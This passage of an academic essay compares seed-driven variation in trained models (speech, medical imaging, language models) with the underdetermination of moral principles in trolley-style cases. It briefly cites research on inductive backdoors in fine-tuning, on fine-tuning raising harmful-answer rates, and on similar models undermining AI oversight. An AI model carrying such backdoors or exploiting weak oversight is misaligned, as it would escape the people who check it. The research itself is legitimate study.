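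Jordan's method also confirms that variation is greater on new inputs. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation after removing luck was 0.034 points on the standard test and 0.071 on a newer set of photographs meant to match it. On sketches of the same kinds of object it was 0.257, over seven times the figure for the standard test but still only about a quarter of a point. Jordan could not explain why variation appears when the inputs change.

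### Replications in speech and medicine

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) replicated the effect in speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* describes how they adapted a two-billion-parameter model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions' word error rates, roughly the percentage of words they got wrong, differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of speech recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The version with the best score on audiobooks had the worst score on Common Voice.

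Comparing the standard deviations of 0.04 and 8.57 is somewhat misleading, because Common Voice is harder and larger error rates tend to vary more. Ginjala and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each standard deviation by the average error rate. This gave 1.1% for the easy audiobooks, 4.7% for harder ones and 18.6% for Common Voice. Difficulty explains part of the increase, but most of it comes from the change from audiobooks to Common Voice.

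All six versions started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training examples and the dropout. With dropout turned off, 78% of the variation in the researchers' main measure of inequality between ethnic groups remained. The order of the examples therefore probably has a large effect on which speakers a model recognises accurately. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six versions' error rates spanned 4.68 points. The usual margin of error, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

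Medical researchers have found similar patterns when testing models on patients from elsewhere. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports four runs of a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Agreement with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.882 on data from the original source (standard deviation 0.009) and 0.410 on an outside dataset (standard deviation 0.057). On the outside dataset, one run detected 16% of the patients who needed a referral and another detected 35%. Both rates would be unacceptable in a clinic. As with the pixelated photographs, the runs all got worse by much more than they differed from each other.

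*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested predictions of death in intensive care and found that seed variation was about eight times as large at outside hospitals as internally. The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measure. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours on scans from Africa. Changing the seed of one component made as much difference as switching systems for the core of the tumour, but far less for the whole tumour.

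These results make it harder to say that one model is better than another. If two runs of the same model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models may also come from their seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that researchers who account for this variation need more evidence to claim that one model is better.

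### Whether scale removes the effect

The accuracy figures from 2020 are out of date. Current image classifiers score far above 75.9%, and BERT is tiny next to current language models. More accurate models also have less room to differ in their predictions. The important question now is whether large models trained on far more data still behave differently when only the random seed changes.

Training a leading model from scratch many times is too expensive, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, a set of fifty training runs, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of these runs to measure how much models of the same size differ in the probabilities they give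 to the next word. The models became more alike early in training, when they had learned only how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though every model was still getting better at prediction.

Later in training, the larger models became more alike again, and the larger they were, the faster this happened. The smallest models ended up about as different from each other as they had been at the start. Predictions of common words agreed well across seeds, but predictions of rare words, which the training data did little to constrain, differed more at the end of training than before it.

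For some skills, the effect of the random seed first rises and then falls as models get larger. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded grew with size until most did. Seeds mattered most at intermediate sizes, where models were large enough to learn the general method but didn't reliably do so.

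They found a similar split in language models after resetting part of the network and retraining it with 80 different seeds. On a multiple-choice exam, some of the models with half a billion parameters scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Models three times as large, trained on the same data, consistently scored about 25% or higher. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms that such skills can appear suddenly and at random during training, in models of up to 410 million parameters.

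Evidence from somewhat larger models is mixed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds, and it still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common benchmark, was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training in models with three billion parameters. The extra stage helped or hurt the same categories of task in all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.

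Many developers fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and the seed can matter here even for larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected its scores more than any change the researchers tried to the data or training method. All three runs still reasoned entirely in Greek, so the training examples evidently determined the language but not how well the model would reason in it. The seed can also affect safety. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model's score for harmful answers was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* reports that some fine-tuning runs extended a pattern perfectly to unseen examples while others failed, with no corresponding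 change in training loss.

The speech experiment is one of the few that varied both the size of the model and the amount of data. When the model had eight billion parameters instead of two, the versions were still only 0.06 points apart on audiobooks, and the gap on Common Voice fell from 8.57 points to 2.66. Ginjala and colleagues used only three seeds for the larger model, but three runs usually span about two thirds of the range that six would, so the smaller number of seeds explains only part of the drop. More data, from more varied recordings, also helped. The researchers varied how strongly the model compresses sound and compared the effect with that of the seed. At 460 hours, the seed mattered more than compression on 23 of 30 measures of inequality between groups of speakers, and at 960 hours on only six. But going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings increased the variation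 between seeds, so quantity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Scale and more varied data therefore seem to reduce the effect without removing it. We have no comparable figures for the leading models of 2026, but comparisons of different models give some indirect evidence that such models increasingly fail alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds a similar trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

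If different companies' models fail alike, separate runs of one company's model probably do too, although these studies didn't test that. If so, there would be less underspecification of the kind that changing seeds can reveal. The models could still be wrong, and their training data could still be consistent with other answers. They learn from much of the same text and have similar designs, so they may all learn the same one of several answers that fit the data.

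## Three problems that are easily confused in moral theory

When trained models agree on every available test but differ on new inputs, engineers can tell them apart by testing them on more inputs. Two moral principles can likewise agree on every case considered so far but differ on new ones. But two moral theories may also agree about every possible case and disagree only about why acts are wrong, and then considering more cases can't distinguish them. A principle can also fit a set of verdicts too closely, by matching verdicts that are mistaken. These problems have different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

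### Principles that agree only so far

R1 and R2 are tied on the verdicts so far, but a verdict about the loop dilemma would settle the choice between them.

Pairs like this also occur in real moral theory. Powers contrasts utilitarians who think the right act is the one that actually does the most good with those who think it is the one the agent could reasonably expect to do the most good. They agree whenever things turn out as expected. But suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that every test suggests is safe, and the patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have known about. The doctor acted wrongly by the first standard and rightly by the second. Someone who has only judged acts that went as planned has no evidence favoring one standard over the other, but can get some by thinking about this case.

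This is the moral counterpart of underspecification, although here we are describing the principles themselves, not a procedure that produces them.

### Theories that agree about every case

Suppose three people accept R1 for different reasons. A Kantian accepts it because harming people as a means without their consent fails to treat them as ends in themselves. A rule consequentialist accepts it because it belongs to the set of principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. A contractualist accepts it because nobody could reasonably reject it. All three apply R1, so they give the same verdict in all 16 cases and in any other case. They still disagree about why it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

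Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of these three theories converge. As Baumann (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, the principles that everyone could rationally will are also the ones that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and the ones that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit thought this reconciled the theories, but Baumann thinks they remain rivals because they give incompatible explanations of the same verdicts.

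In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) call this the underdetermination of moral theory by "deontic content", meaning everything a theory implies about which acts are permissible. They formalize a theory as two parts, a list of the properties that matter in each situation and a specification of which sets of properties outweigh others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. Two theories can differ in both parts and still permit the same options in every situation.

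R1 provides a simple example. Suppose the agent can either act or do nothing. On one theory, the only property that matters is the compound property of using someone as a means without consent, which counts against an act. On another, use as a means and consent matter separately. Using someone as a means counts against an act, and consent cancels that objection. Both theories condemn exactly the acts that R1 condemns. If a volunteer dies as the means of rescue, both permit the act, but only the second implies that there was an objection for the volunteer's consent to cancel.

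No further verdict can settle this disagreement, because the theories agree in every possible case and any verdict we add will fit both or contradict both. They would be a single rule in the earlier count of 65,536, where a rule is defined only by its 16 answers.

Some philosophers think that nearly every theory has a rival like this. "Consequentializers" take whatever matters in a non-consequentialist theory, such as not using people, and treat it as part of the value of an act's consequences. They then adjust the weights until their theory gives the same verdicts. "Deontologizers", whom Baumann discusses in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025), construct deontological theories that match the verdicts of consequentialist ones.

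Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show that consequentializing has limits. A guest who can choose a large, medium or small slice of cake may politely take the medium or the small one. If there is no large slice, the medium one is the biggest, and only the small one is polite. A theory that permits whichever options rank highest would have to rank the small and medium slices equally in the first situation but the small one higher in the second. The consequentializer can avoid this inconsistency by describing the options so fully that none of them appears in two situations, but then the ranking only repeats the list of verdicts.

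### Telling permanent from temporary agreement

Two theories can seem to agree about everything only because nobody has considered a case where they disagree. Dietrich and List describe a theory that requires agents to violate as few rights as possible, and a stricter theory that permits only acts that violate none. The two theories agree whenever the agent has an option that violates no rights. When every option violates some right, the stricter theory permits nothing, while the other permits the option with the fewest violations. Someone who had never considered such a dilemma might think that the theories differed only in their explanations.

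Whether two theories agree can also depend on what we count as a verdict. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a chapter of Baumann's book, discusses a president who must decide whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers think that the president should do it and that it is therefore right. Others think that the president should do it but would still be acting wrongly. The two sides agree if a verdict is only about what to do, but disagree if it is about whether the act is wrong.

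Trained models can also agree on every input but differ internally. Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Networks can also differ in how they reach the same outputs. One might work out R1's answers from M and C, while another might have memorised all 16. An engineer who only wants predictions can use either. With realistic models, however, nobody can check every input, so models that agree on all the inputs checked may still disagree on others.

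The philosopher Jamie Dreier argues that moral theories that agree everywhere differ only in notation, which would make them like the two networks with swapped neurons. *Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of Baumann's book, compares this view with an argument by W. V. O. Quine, who imagined exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new theory appears to contradict the old one, but it makes the same predictions and differs only in its use of words.

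Baumann replies that "electron" gets its meaning from physical theory, whereas we have some grasp of what a good outcome is before we adopt any moral theory. Kantians who are told that they are really just promoting good outcomes can therefore deny it, and needn't treat it as a new use of the word "good". The volunteer example supports Baumann, because we can understand the question of whether consent cancels a wrong or there was never a wrong to cancel, even though no verdict depends on the answer.

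### Principles that also fit the mistakes

All the problems so far can arise when every verdict is correct. Overfitting becomes a danger when some verdicts are mistakes, and Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, argues that philosophers should expect some mistakes. Even if each verdict is probably right, a large collection probably contains an error. If each of 40 verdicts independently has a 95% chance of being right, there is an 87% chance that at least one is wrong. Taking more care won't remove every mistake. Williamson thinks people often judge cases by mental shortcuts, and someone who carefully applies a faulty shortcut will still get the wrong answer.

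Williamson uses curve-fitting to explain what happens if we insist on matching every verdict anyway. Suppose a scientist has measured *y* at *n* different values of *x*. There is always a polynomial that passes exactly through all *n* points:

*y* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>*n*−2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>

The equation has *n* adjustable numbers, or "degrees of freedom", one for each point. If one of the measurements is wrong, the curve passes through that point too, so the equation is false. New measurements will almost certainly miss the curve. The scientist can restore a perfect fit by adding more terms, but the new curve may behave quite differently from the old one away from the original points. Repeating this needn't bring the equation closer to the truth, and the curve may swing more and more wildly. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers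 and can't pass through every point, so a bad measurement tends to stand out.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose a railway employee diverts the trolley towards someone who has consented, and the harm is a side effect. Our judge, who has a grudge against the railway, mistakenly calls this wrong. There are still 256 rules that fit all eight verdicts, but all are now false because each reproduces the mistake.

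R1 fits only seven of the eight verdicts. We could make it fit the eighth by adding a clause that also condemns an act when the victim consents, the agent works for the railway and the harm is a side effect. But that clause would also condemn a railway employee who collides with a consenting man on the narrow footbridge, a case the judge never considered. If we leave R1 unchanged, we have a reason to re-examine the eighth verdict.

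Powers finds a real example in Kant's moral philosophy. One of Kant's basic principles requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. This principle applies to everyone, so it seems to condemn a marriage contract that makes the wife subordinate to the husband. But people around Kant accepted such contracts. To match their verdict, a model-builder could add a clause about the superiority of husbands, a claim Kant did make. Powers suggests only that the resulting model is overfitted, not that Kant reasoned this way.

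With the extra clause, the model now predicts that inequality is also acceptable outside marriage, in incomes and in public life. Its fit with the accepted verdict does little to support it, because someone willing to add clauses like this could have fitted the opposite verdict just as easily. And because the model fits the mistaken verdict, nothing prompts its builder to question that verdict.

Adding a condition isn't always overfitting, though. Williamson thinks philosophers overfitted when they kept adding conditions to the definition of knowledge to deal with one counterexample after another. But he also rejects the simple definition they started from, on which knowledge is justified true belief. He gives an example from logic where added complexity succeeded. Saul Kripke added possible worlds to logicians' formal models so that the models could handle words like "necessarily".

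Philosophers also risk dismissing correct verdicts as mistakes, because a verdict that doesn't fit a simple principle may show that the principle is too simple. Greco (2025), reviewing Williamson's finished book, notes that Williamson is known for accepting consequences that other philosophers try hard to avoid.

### Solving one problem and keeping another

Before the judge makes a mistake, R1 is underdetermined but not overfitted. It is short, has no special exceptions and fits only correct verdicts, but the same is true of R2. After the mistake, removing the clause about railway employees fixes the overfitting but doesn't help us choose among R1 to R4, since each of them fits the same seven verdicts. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between otherwise equally good models, but simplicity doesn't break the tie between R1 and R2.

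A principle can also be overfitted without being underdetermined. If the judge gave verdicts on all 16 cases and got one wrong, only one of the 65,536 rules would fit all the verdicts, and that rule would be false.

The remedies can work against each other. Collecting more verdicts eliminates rival principles, but each new verdict may be mistaken, and Powers warns that fitting a model to more cases increases the risk of overfitting. Allowing for mistakes reduces that risk but makes some of the eliminated principles viable again. Powers advises being more selective about which cases to fit.

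### Baumann's sceptical argument

Baumann argues that if moral theories have rivals that agree with them about every case, we should doubt the theories. The argument adapts a well-known challenge to scientific realism, the view that we should believe what our best theories tell us about things we can't observe. It has three premises:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that return the same verdict in every case.
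2. Some of these rivals are as believable as the theories themselves.
3. If two rival theories are equally believable, we should suspend belief in both.

The conclusion is that we should suspend belief in even our best moral theories. Baumann claims only that the argument is at least as strong in ethics as in science, and doesn't defend the work of Parfit or the consequentializers. The argument is aimed at moral realists who think we can know moral truths, so it doesn't threaten someone who thinks only that such truths exist.

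Baumann considers the first premise trivially true, because it doesn't require the rivals to be plausible. For example, one rival to R1 gives the same verdicts but explains them by the wishes of a railway god. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

A realist can challenge the second premise by arguing that verdicts aren't the only evidence. One theory may be simpler than another, or fit better with the rest of what we believe. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025) argues that such virtues can resolve underdetermination in scientific practice. Some anti-realists reply that simplicity makes a theory more convenient but no more likely to be true. Baumann thinks moral sceptics should avoid that reply, because it implies that an elegant theory is no more plausible than a complicated, ad hoc one with the same verdicts.

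Baumann prefers to argue that the theoretical virtues may not settle the matter. Consequentializers say that their theory respects the attractive idea that it can't be wrong to do what has the best outcome. Their critics say that it gives the wrong reasons even when its verdicts are right. It is hard to see how to weigh these points. Baumann adds that a sceptic about science has to find believable rivals to many theories, each with its own subject. A moral theory usually claims to cover all of morality, so a sceptic about morality would need only one believable rival to the best theory.

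This makes a tie possible but doesn't show that there is one, and Baumann admits that nobody can be sure while philosophers disagree about which theory is best. Baumann also notes that ethicists often reject a theory because they find its explanations implausible, but thinks this doesn't affect the general point. It seems to matter more than Baumann allows, because if people can judge explanations directly, they have evidence that could favour one of two theories with identical verdicts.

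Another objection is that one of the tied theories may still be true. The number of stars in the universe, for example, is either odd or even, although we may never know which. Baumann thinks morality is more like the meaning of words. It is hard to believe that a word has a correct meaning its speakers could never discover. Our location and instruments keep us from counting the stars, but no similar obstacle would explain why we could never find out what makes everyday acts wrong.

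Even if this objection succeeds, it doesn't refute the third premise. Someone who thinks one of two theories is true, but has no idea which, has suspended belief in each of them. The objection shows only that we can suspend belief in this way and remain realists.

Realists can also reply that they usually claim only that we know some moral truths, and that all the tied theories give the same verdicts about which acts are wrong. They might even become more confident in those verdicts, since several theories support them. Baumann replies that incompatible theories can't all be true, and that a false theory's matching verdict adds no support. Baumann also doubts that many realists would be satisfied with knowing which acts are wrong but not why. In science, people who believe only a theory's claims about observable things count as anti-realists.

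The claim about false theories seems too strong. Newton's physics is, strictly speaking, false, but its predictions are still good evidence of where a planet will be. Whether the theories' verdicts were derived independently matters more. Consequentializers build their theories to copy another theory's verdicts, so the agreement adds no new evidence. Parfit's convergence would be better evidence, because he argued for it from the theories' own starting points, although he also revised the theories in the process.

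### Whether the argument applies to temporary ties

Philosophers of science distinguish permanent underdetermination, which no evidence could end, from temporary underdetermination, which lasts only until new evidence arrives. Kyle Stanford argued in 2001 that underdetermination in science is a temporary but recurring problem. Many scientific realists reject the sceptical argument because later evidence has so often distinguished between theories that had fitted all the evidence available at the time. Baumann thinks moral realists may not be able to give this reply. If Parfit is right, the three theories share their principles, so they will also agree about cases nobody has thought of yet.

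Some of the other rivals may be less permanent. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* points out that consequentializers copy the features that a theory cares about, so their version will agree with the original about new cases too. Deontologizers copy only the verdicts, so if they don't yet know all of them, their version may disagree with the original about a new kind of case, such as how to treat a conscious AI.

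R1 and R2 are only temporarily tied, so Baumann's argument needs some changes before it applies to them. The first premise has to be weakened to the claim that they fit the same available verdicts. The second is plausible for this pair, since they are equally short. But Baumann's point that one tie is enough no longer applies, because R1 and R2 concern only one kind of case, harming one person to save others. A sceptic about moral principles in general would have to find an equally believable rival for each principle separately.

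The third premise still holds, but only until we have more verdicts. Someone who can't choose between R1 and R2 should believe neither for now, and should think about the loop dilemma. They can't choose because they haven't judged the cases that would separate the two principles, so their ignorance gives them no reason to doubt that one of the principles is right.

In practice, though, a temporary tie can be more serious than a permanent one. The Kantian and the rule consequentialist who both accept R1 agree about what to do in the loop dilemma, even if neither can prove that their explanation is right. Someone who can't choose between R1 and R2 doesn't know whether it is wrong to divert the trolley, because the two principles disagree about this case.

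Settling one tie may also leave others. In the running example, eight more correct verdicts would settle all 16 cases. But if we then noticed a fifth feature that might matter, such as whether the victim had caused the danger, up to half of the possible cases would have no verdict. Stanford describes this recurring pattern in science. Each tie can be broken, but someone who applies a principle to an unfamiliar case may still be relying on a choice that their verdicts haven't yet settled.

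## The argument from trained models to moral principles

A network adjusts millions of numbers until its outputs match the labels. A philosopher proposes a principle in words and checks it against a few dozen cases. Findings about networks can still bear on moral principles if the two searches have the same structure, which requires the following parts to correspond:

| Machine learning | Moral inquiry | Running example |
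|---|---|---|
| Training data | Verdicts about cases | The eight verdicts where M and P have the same value |
| Model class | The principles that the available language can express | All 65,536 rules over M, P, C and E |
| Error | The share of verdicts that a principle contradicts | Zero for R1 to R4 |
| Inductive bias | A preference for simple or familiar principles | Preferring R1 and R2 because they mention fewer features |
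| Seed | Accidents of inquiry, such as which idea someone meets first | Trying M before P |
| Deployment | Applying the principle to new cases | The loop dilemma |

The correspondence is loosest for the seed, because nobody can rerun a philosopher's education with different accidents, though such accidents surely happen. A student who has just read Kant will have the phrase "merely as a means" in mind when considering the footbridge dilemma, and will probably try M first. Another who has been reading about the psychology of violence may try P. Each finds a principle that fits and may see no reason to keep looking.

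With these correspondences, the argument runs as follows:

1. Finding a principle from verdicts is a search for a rule that fits finite data.
2. The verdicts leave many rules that fit about equally well.
3. Some of these rules disagree about cases that matter.
4. The search has no reliable means of picking the right one.

Therefore, a principle's good fit is weak evidence that it is right about new cases.

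The conclusion applies only to new cases, which combine features in ways the verdicts don't cover. A perfect fit to the verdicts gives no information by itself about these cases, as the count of 256 rules showed.

The experiments on networks mainly bear on premise 4, because they show that a learner's biases don't always settle the choice between rival rules. People's biases differ from those of networks, so the premise needs a separate defence for people.

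### Intuitions about general principles

Premise 1 may seem to leave out part of what ethicists do. They have intuitions about general principles as well as about cases. *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, the first part of Baumann's book, treats this as a complication for the comparison with science. Ethicists can also change their verdicts. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described someone who sometimes revises a principle to fit a verdict and sometimes revises a verdict to fit a principle, until the two agree. He called the result *reflective equilibrium*. *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie 2013) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who had written that we amend a rule of inference if it leads to an inference we won't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't amend.

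Allowing a principle to contradict one of the eight verdicts makes the problem worse, since it raises the number of acceptable rules from 256 to 2,304. Intuitions about principles are more helpful. Suppose our judge finds it obvious that using someone as a means without their consent is always wrong. This settles the loop dilemma, whether or not the agent works for the railway, and leaves 64 of the 256 rules. Of the four short principles, only R1 and R4 remain.

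Philosophers differ on how much weight such an intuition should have. Some think that certain principles are self-evident, so that anyone who understands them properly is justified in believing them. Michael Huemer holds that if something seems true, we have some reason to believe it, unless we have grounds for doubt. Others just say that they are more confident of the principle than of the verdicts against it.

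Lerner and Leslie think that a common mistake undermines all three views. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although male ducks don't, because it is a *generic*, a generalisation that tolerates exceptions. "All ducks lay eggs" is false, but people often mistakenly accept it. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw pictures of eight invented animals called gorps, six of which had curly hair. The children said yes in 21% of trials when asked whether all *these* gorps had curly hair, but in 51% when asked whether all gorps did, even though they could still see the two that didn't.

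Lerner and Leslie argue that people make the same mistake about moral principles. "Using people is wrong" may be true in the way "ducks lay eggs" is true. If our judge finds it obvious in that sense, the loop dilemma could be an exception, and the intuition doesn't support R1 over R2. The adults in the gorp experiment didn't make the children's mistake, so the experiment is weak evidence about philosophers who have thought hard about the word "always". But if the judge's intuition came from a life in which M and P always went together, it contains no more information about the loop dilemma than the eight verdicts do. The same life could have made it seem obvious that pushing someone to their death without consent is always wrong.

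Premise 1 therefore needs to count convictions about principles as data too, but the data are still finite. Reaching equilibrium doesn't settle the matter either, since one person could reach it with R1 and another with R2. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, say there is considerable evidence that the results of this kind of adjustment are fragile and unreliable. They think a method of inference is justified by how often its conclusions are likely to be correct.

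### Whether there is a principle to find

Particularists have a more basic objection to premise 1, because they doubt that morality depends on principles at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes several versions of particularism. Some particularists deny that there are any moral principles, while others say only that no finite set of principles could explain every moral truth.

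Their best-known argument starts from the claim that the force of a reason can change with context. The fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral. But this claim is compatible with principles. R1, for example, counts using someone as a means against an act only if the victim hasn't consented.

Most particularists and most of their opponents accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So if the four features in the example were the only ones that mattered, the moral truth would have to be one of the 65,536 lists of answers. But both sides agree that a mere list isn't a principle, because it may include irrelevant details and doesn't explain anything. A particularist can accept that there is a correct list but deny that any short rule generates it.

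Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, emphasise how closely our moral judgments follow descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to judging it wrong. They argue that we learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples, yet can apply them to acts unlike any we have met. This would be a mystery if right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, so they conclude that there must be such a pattern and that we must have picked it up.

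This implies that competent speakers know how to apply a word to new cases, but premise 4 can still be true because several patterns can fit the same examples. Suppose two children learn "wrong" from the eight verdicts, one by noticing M and the other by noticing P. They will use the word in the same way, with no reason to correct each other, until someone describes the loop dilemma. Their agreement up to that point shows that each has learned a pattern, but not that they have learned the same one.

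Particularists can also deny that a pattern is necessary. *Shapelessness and predication* defends the view that the acts that fall under a moral concept share no natural feature. It aims to show only that Jackson, Pettit and Smith's objection is weaker than it looks, not that the view is true. John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, compared moral knowledge to perception. On his account, a good person sees what a situation requires without applying a universal principle.

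Giving up principles doesn't remove the difficulty, though. One way to judge a new case without a general rule is to give it the same verdict as the most similar case already judged. Harman and Kulkarni mention such "nearest neighbor" methods, some of which do as well as any rule could, given enough data. When the agent is an ordinary bystander, the loop dilemma differs from the footbridge dilemma only in P and from the switch dilemma only in M. The judge condemned the act on the footbridge and permitted the one at the switch, so the loop dilemma's two nearest neighbors have opposite verdicts. To break the tie, we would have to know whether M or P matters more.

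A particularist might say that a wise person just sees the answer. But that person's sensitivity developed through a finite number of experiences, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think moral skill can fail in entirely new circumstances. If particularism is true, a short principle is also less trustworthy, because a bias towards simple rules helps only when the truth is fairly simple, as Mingard and colleagues found with neural networks.

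### Concepts that exclude strange rules

One objection to premise 2 is that it counts rules nobody would ever consider. Goodman raised the underlying problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and also the prediction that they will be grue and therefore blue, but everyone expects green.

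We can invent a moral word of the same kind, *mush*. An agent mushes a victim if the agent either is a railway employee and pushes the victim, or is not a railway employee and uses harm to the victim as a means. The principle "it is wrong to mush someone without their consent" fits all eight verdicts. It agrees with R2 about railway employees and with R1 about everyone else.

"Mush" seems contrived because we defined it from M, P and E. But people who grew up with "mush" and its mirror image, which applies to employees who use the harm as a means and to other agents who push, would have to define "means" with a clause about railway employees. "Means" would seem just as contrived to them, and they could state the mush principle as briefly as we state R1. The length of a principle therefore depends on the language we state it in, so a preference for short principles is partly a preference for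 our own vocabulary.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue". Entrenchment eliminates many moral rules too. Suppose everyone agrees that working for the railway makes no difference and that the victim's consent always makes the act permissible. Of the 256 rules that fit, only R1, R2, R3 and R4 satisfy both conditions.

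So the objection is right about the number of rivals, but the argument needs only two plausible ones that give different answers in an important case. The four remaining principles give every possible combination of answers to the loop dilemma and the collision on the narrow footbridge. "Means" and "push" are both ordinary, entrenched words, so we can't tell from their familiarity which one the judge's verdicts depend on.

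### Cases that philosophers design

Philosophers also invent cases to separate theories, and two well-chosen cases would be enough to distinguish R1 to R4. Powers found 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm, many with further variations. Nobody would get such a collection by sampling ordinary life. The ability to invent cases may be the best reason to think that moral principles are less underdetermined than trained models.

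To design such a case, however, a philosopher usually needs to have thought of both rivals, because nobody will try varying a feature on its own without noticing that it might matter. Adding cases can also reveal that the list of features was too short. Suppose a doctor kills a healthy patient with a drug and uses the organs to save five others. This is harm as a means, without a push or consent, so if our judge condemns it, we can reject R2 and R3. Suppose the judge also permits diverting the trolley in the loop dilemma. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced that dilemma in 1985, thought this was permissible if diverting the trolley was permissible without the loop. The four features describe the doctor's act and the diversion in the same way, so no rule that uses only those features can fit both verdicts.

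The judge could change one of the verdicts or look for a fifth feature, such as whether the agent redirects an existing threat or creates a new one. With five features there are 32 possible cases. Ten have verdicts and 22 are still open, so 2<sup>22</sup> rules (about four million) fit the verdicts. Most of these are as silly as the mush principle, but some may be serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

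Powers also doubts that we should fit principles to very elaborate cases. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading towards five people. If we turn the trolley, it will hit one person, and the impact on that person will stop the tractor. In a second version, as it turns, the trolley presses a switch that stops the tractor, so hitting the person contributes nothing to the rescue. The two versions differ in M, and nobody pushes anyone in either, so we can use them to tell R1 from R2.

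Powers suggests that a model of when to harm one person to save many may not have to accommodate the Tractor Cases. The footbridge and switch dilemmas are cleaner, because a single simple description covers both. This is sensible advice for avoiding overfitting, but here it would have us keep two cases in which M and P coincide and discard one in which they do not. Powers allows that some cases like these may turn out to be very important for other reasons.

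### Whether the disagreements matter

Critics of premise 3 can pose a dilemma. If two principles disagree on common cases, we have probably judged some of those cases already. If they disagree only on rare cases, such as having to stop a tractor with a trolley, it may not matter much which principle we use.

But a case can become important before anyone has a settled view of it. For most of history, when a person's brain permanently stopped working, their breathing and heartbeat soon stopped too. Someone who thought it wrong to take vital organs from the living could have judged who was alive by either the heart or the brain and reached the same verdict. Then hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which could keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Once surgeons could transplant organs, they had to decide whether it was wrong to remove a beating heart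 from such a patient. Long experience with the dead and dying hadn't settled this, because the heart and brain had nearly always stopped at about the same time.

Premise 3 is therefore true of some rival principles and false of others. Which ones it is true of can change with technology, and we can't work that out in advance by counting rules.

### When finite data support a generalisation

People and machines do learn from finite data, though premise 4 may seem to rule this out. Harman and Kulkarni explain one of the mathematical guarantees that such learning is possible. It applies to a method they call enumerative induction, which picks the rule in a given class that makes the fewest errors on the data. Whether the method works depends on how limited the class is.

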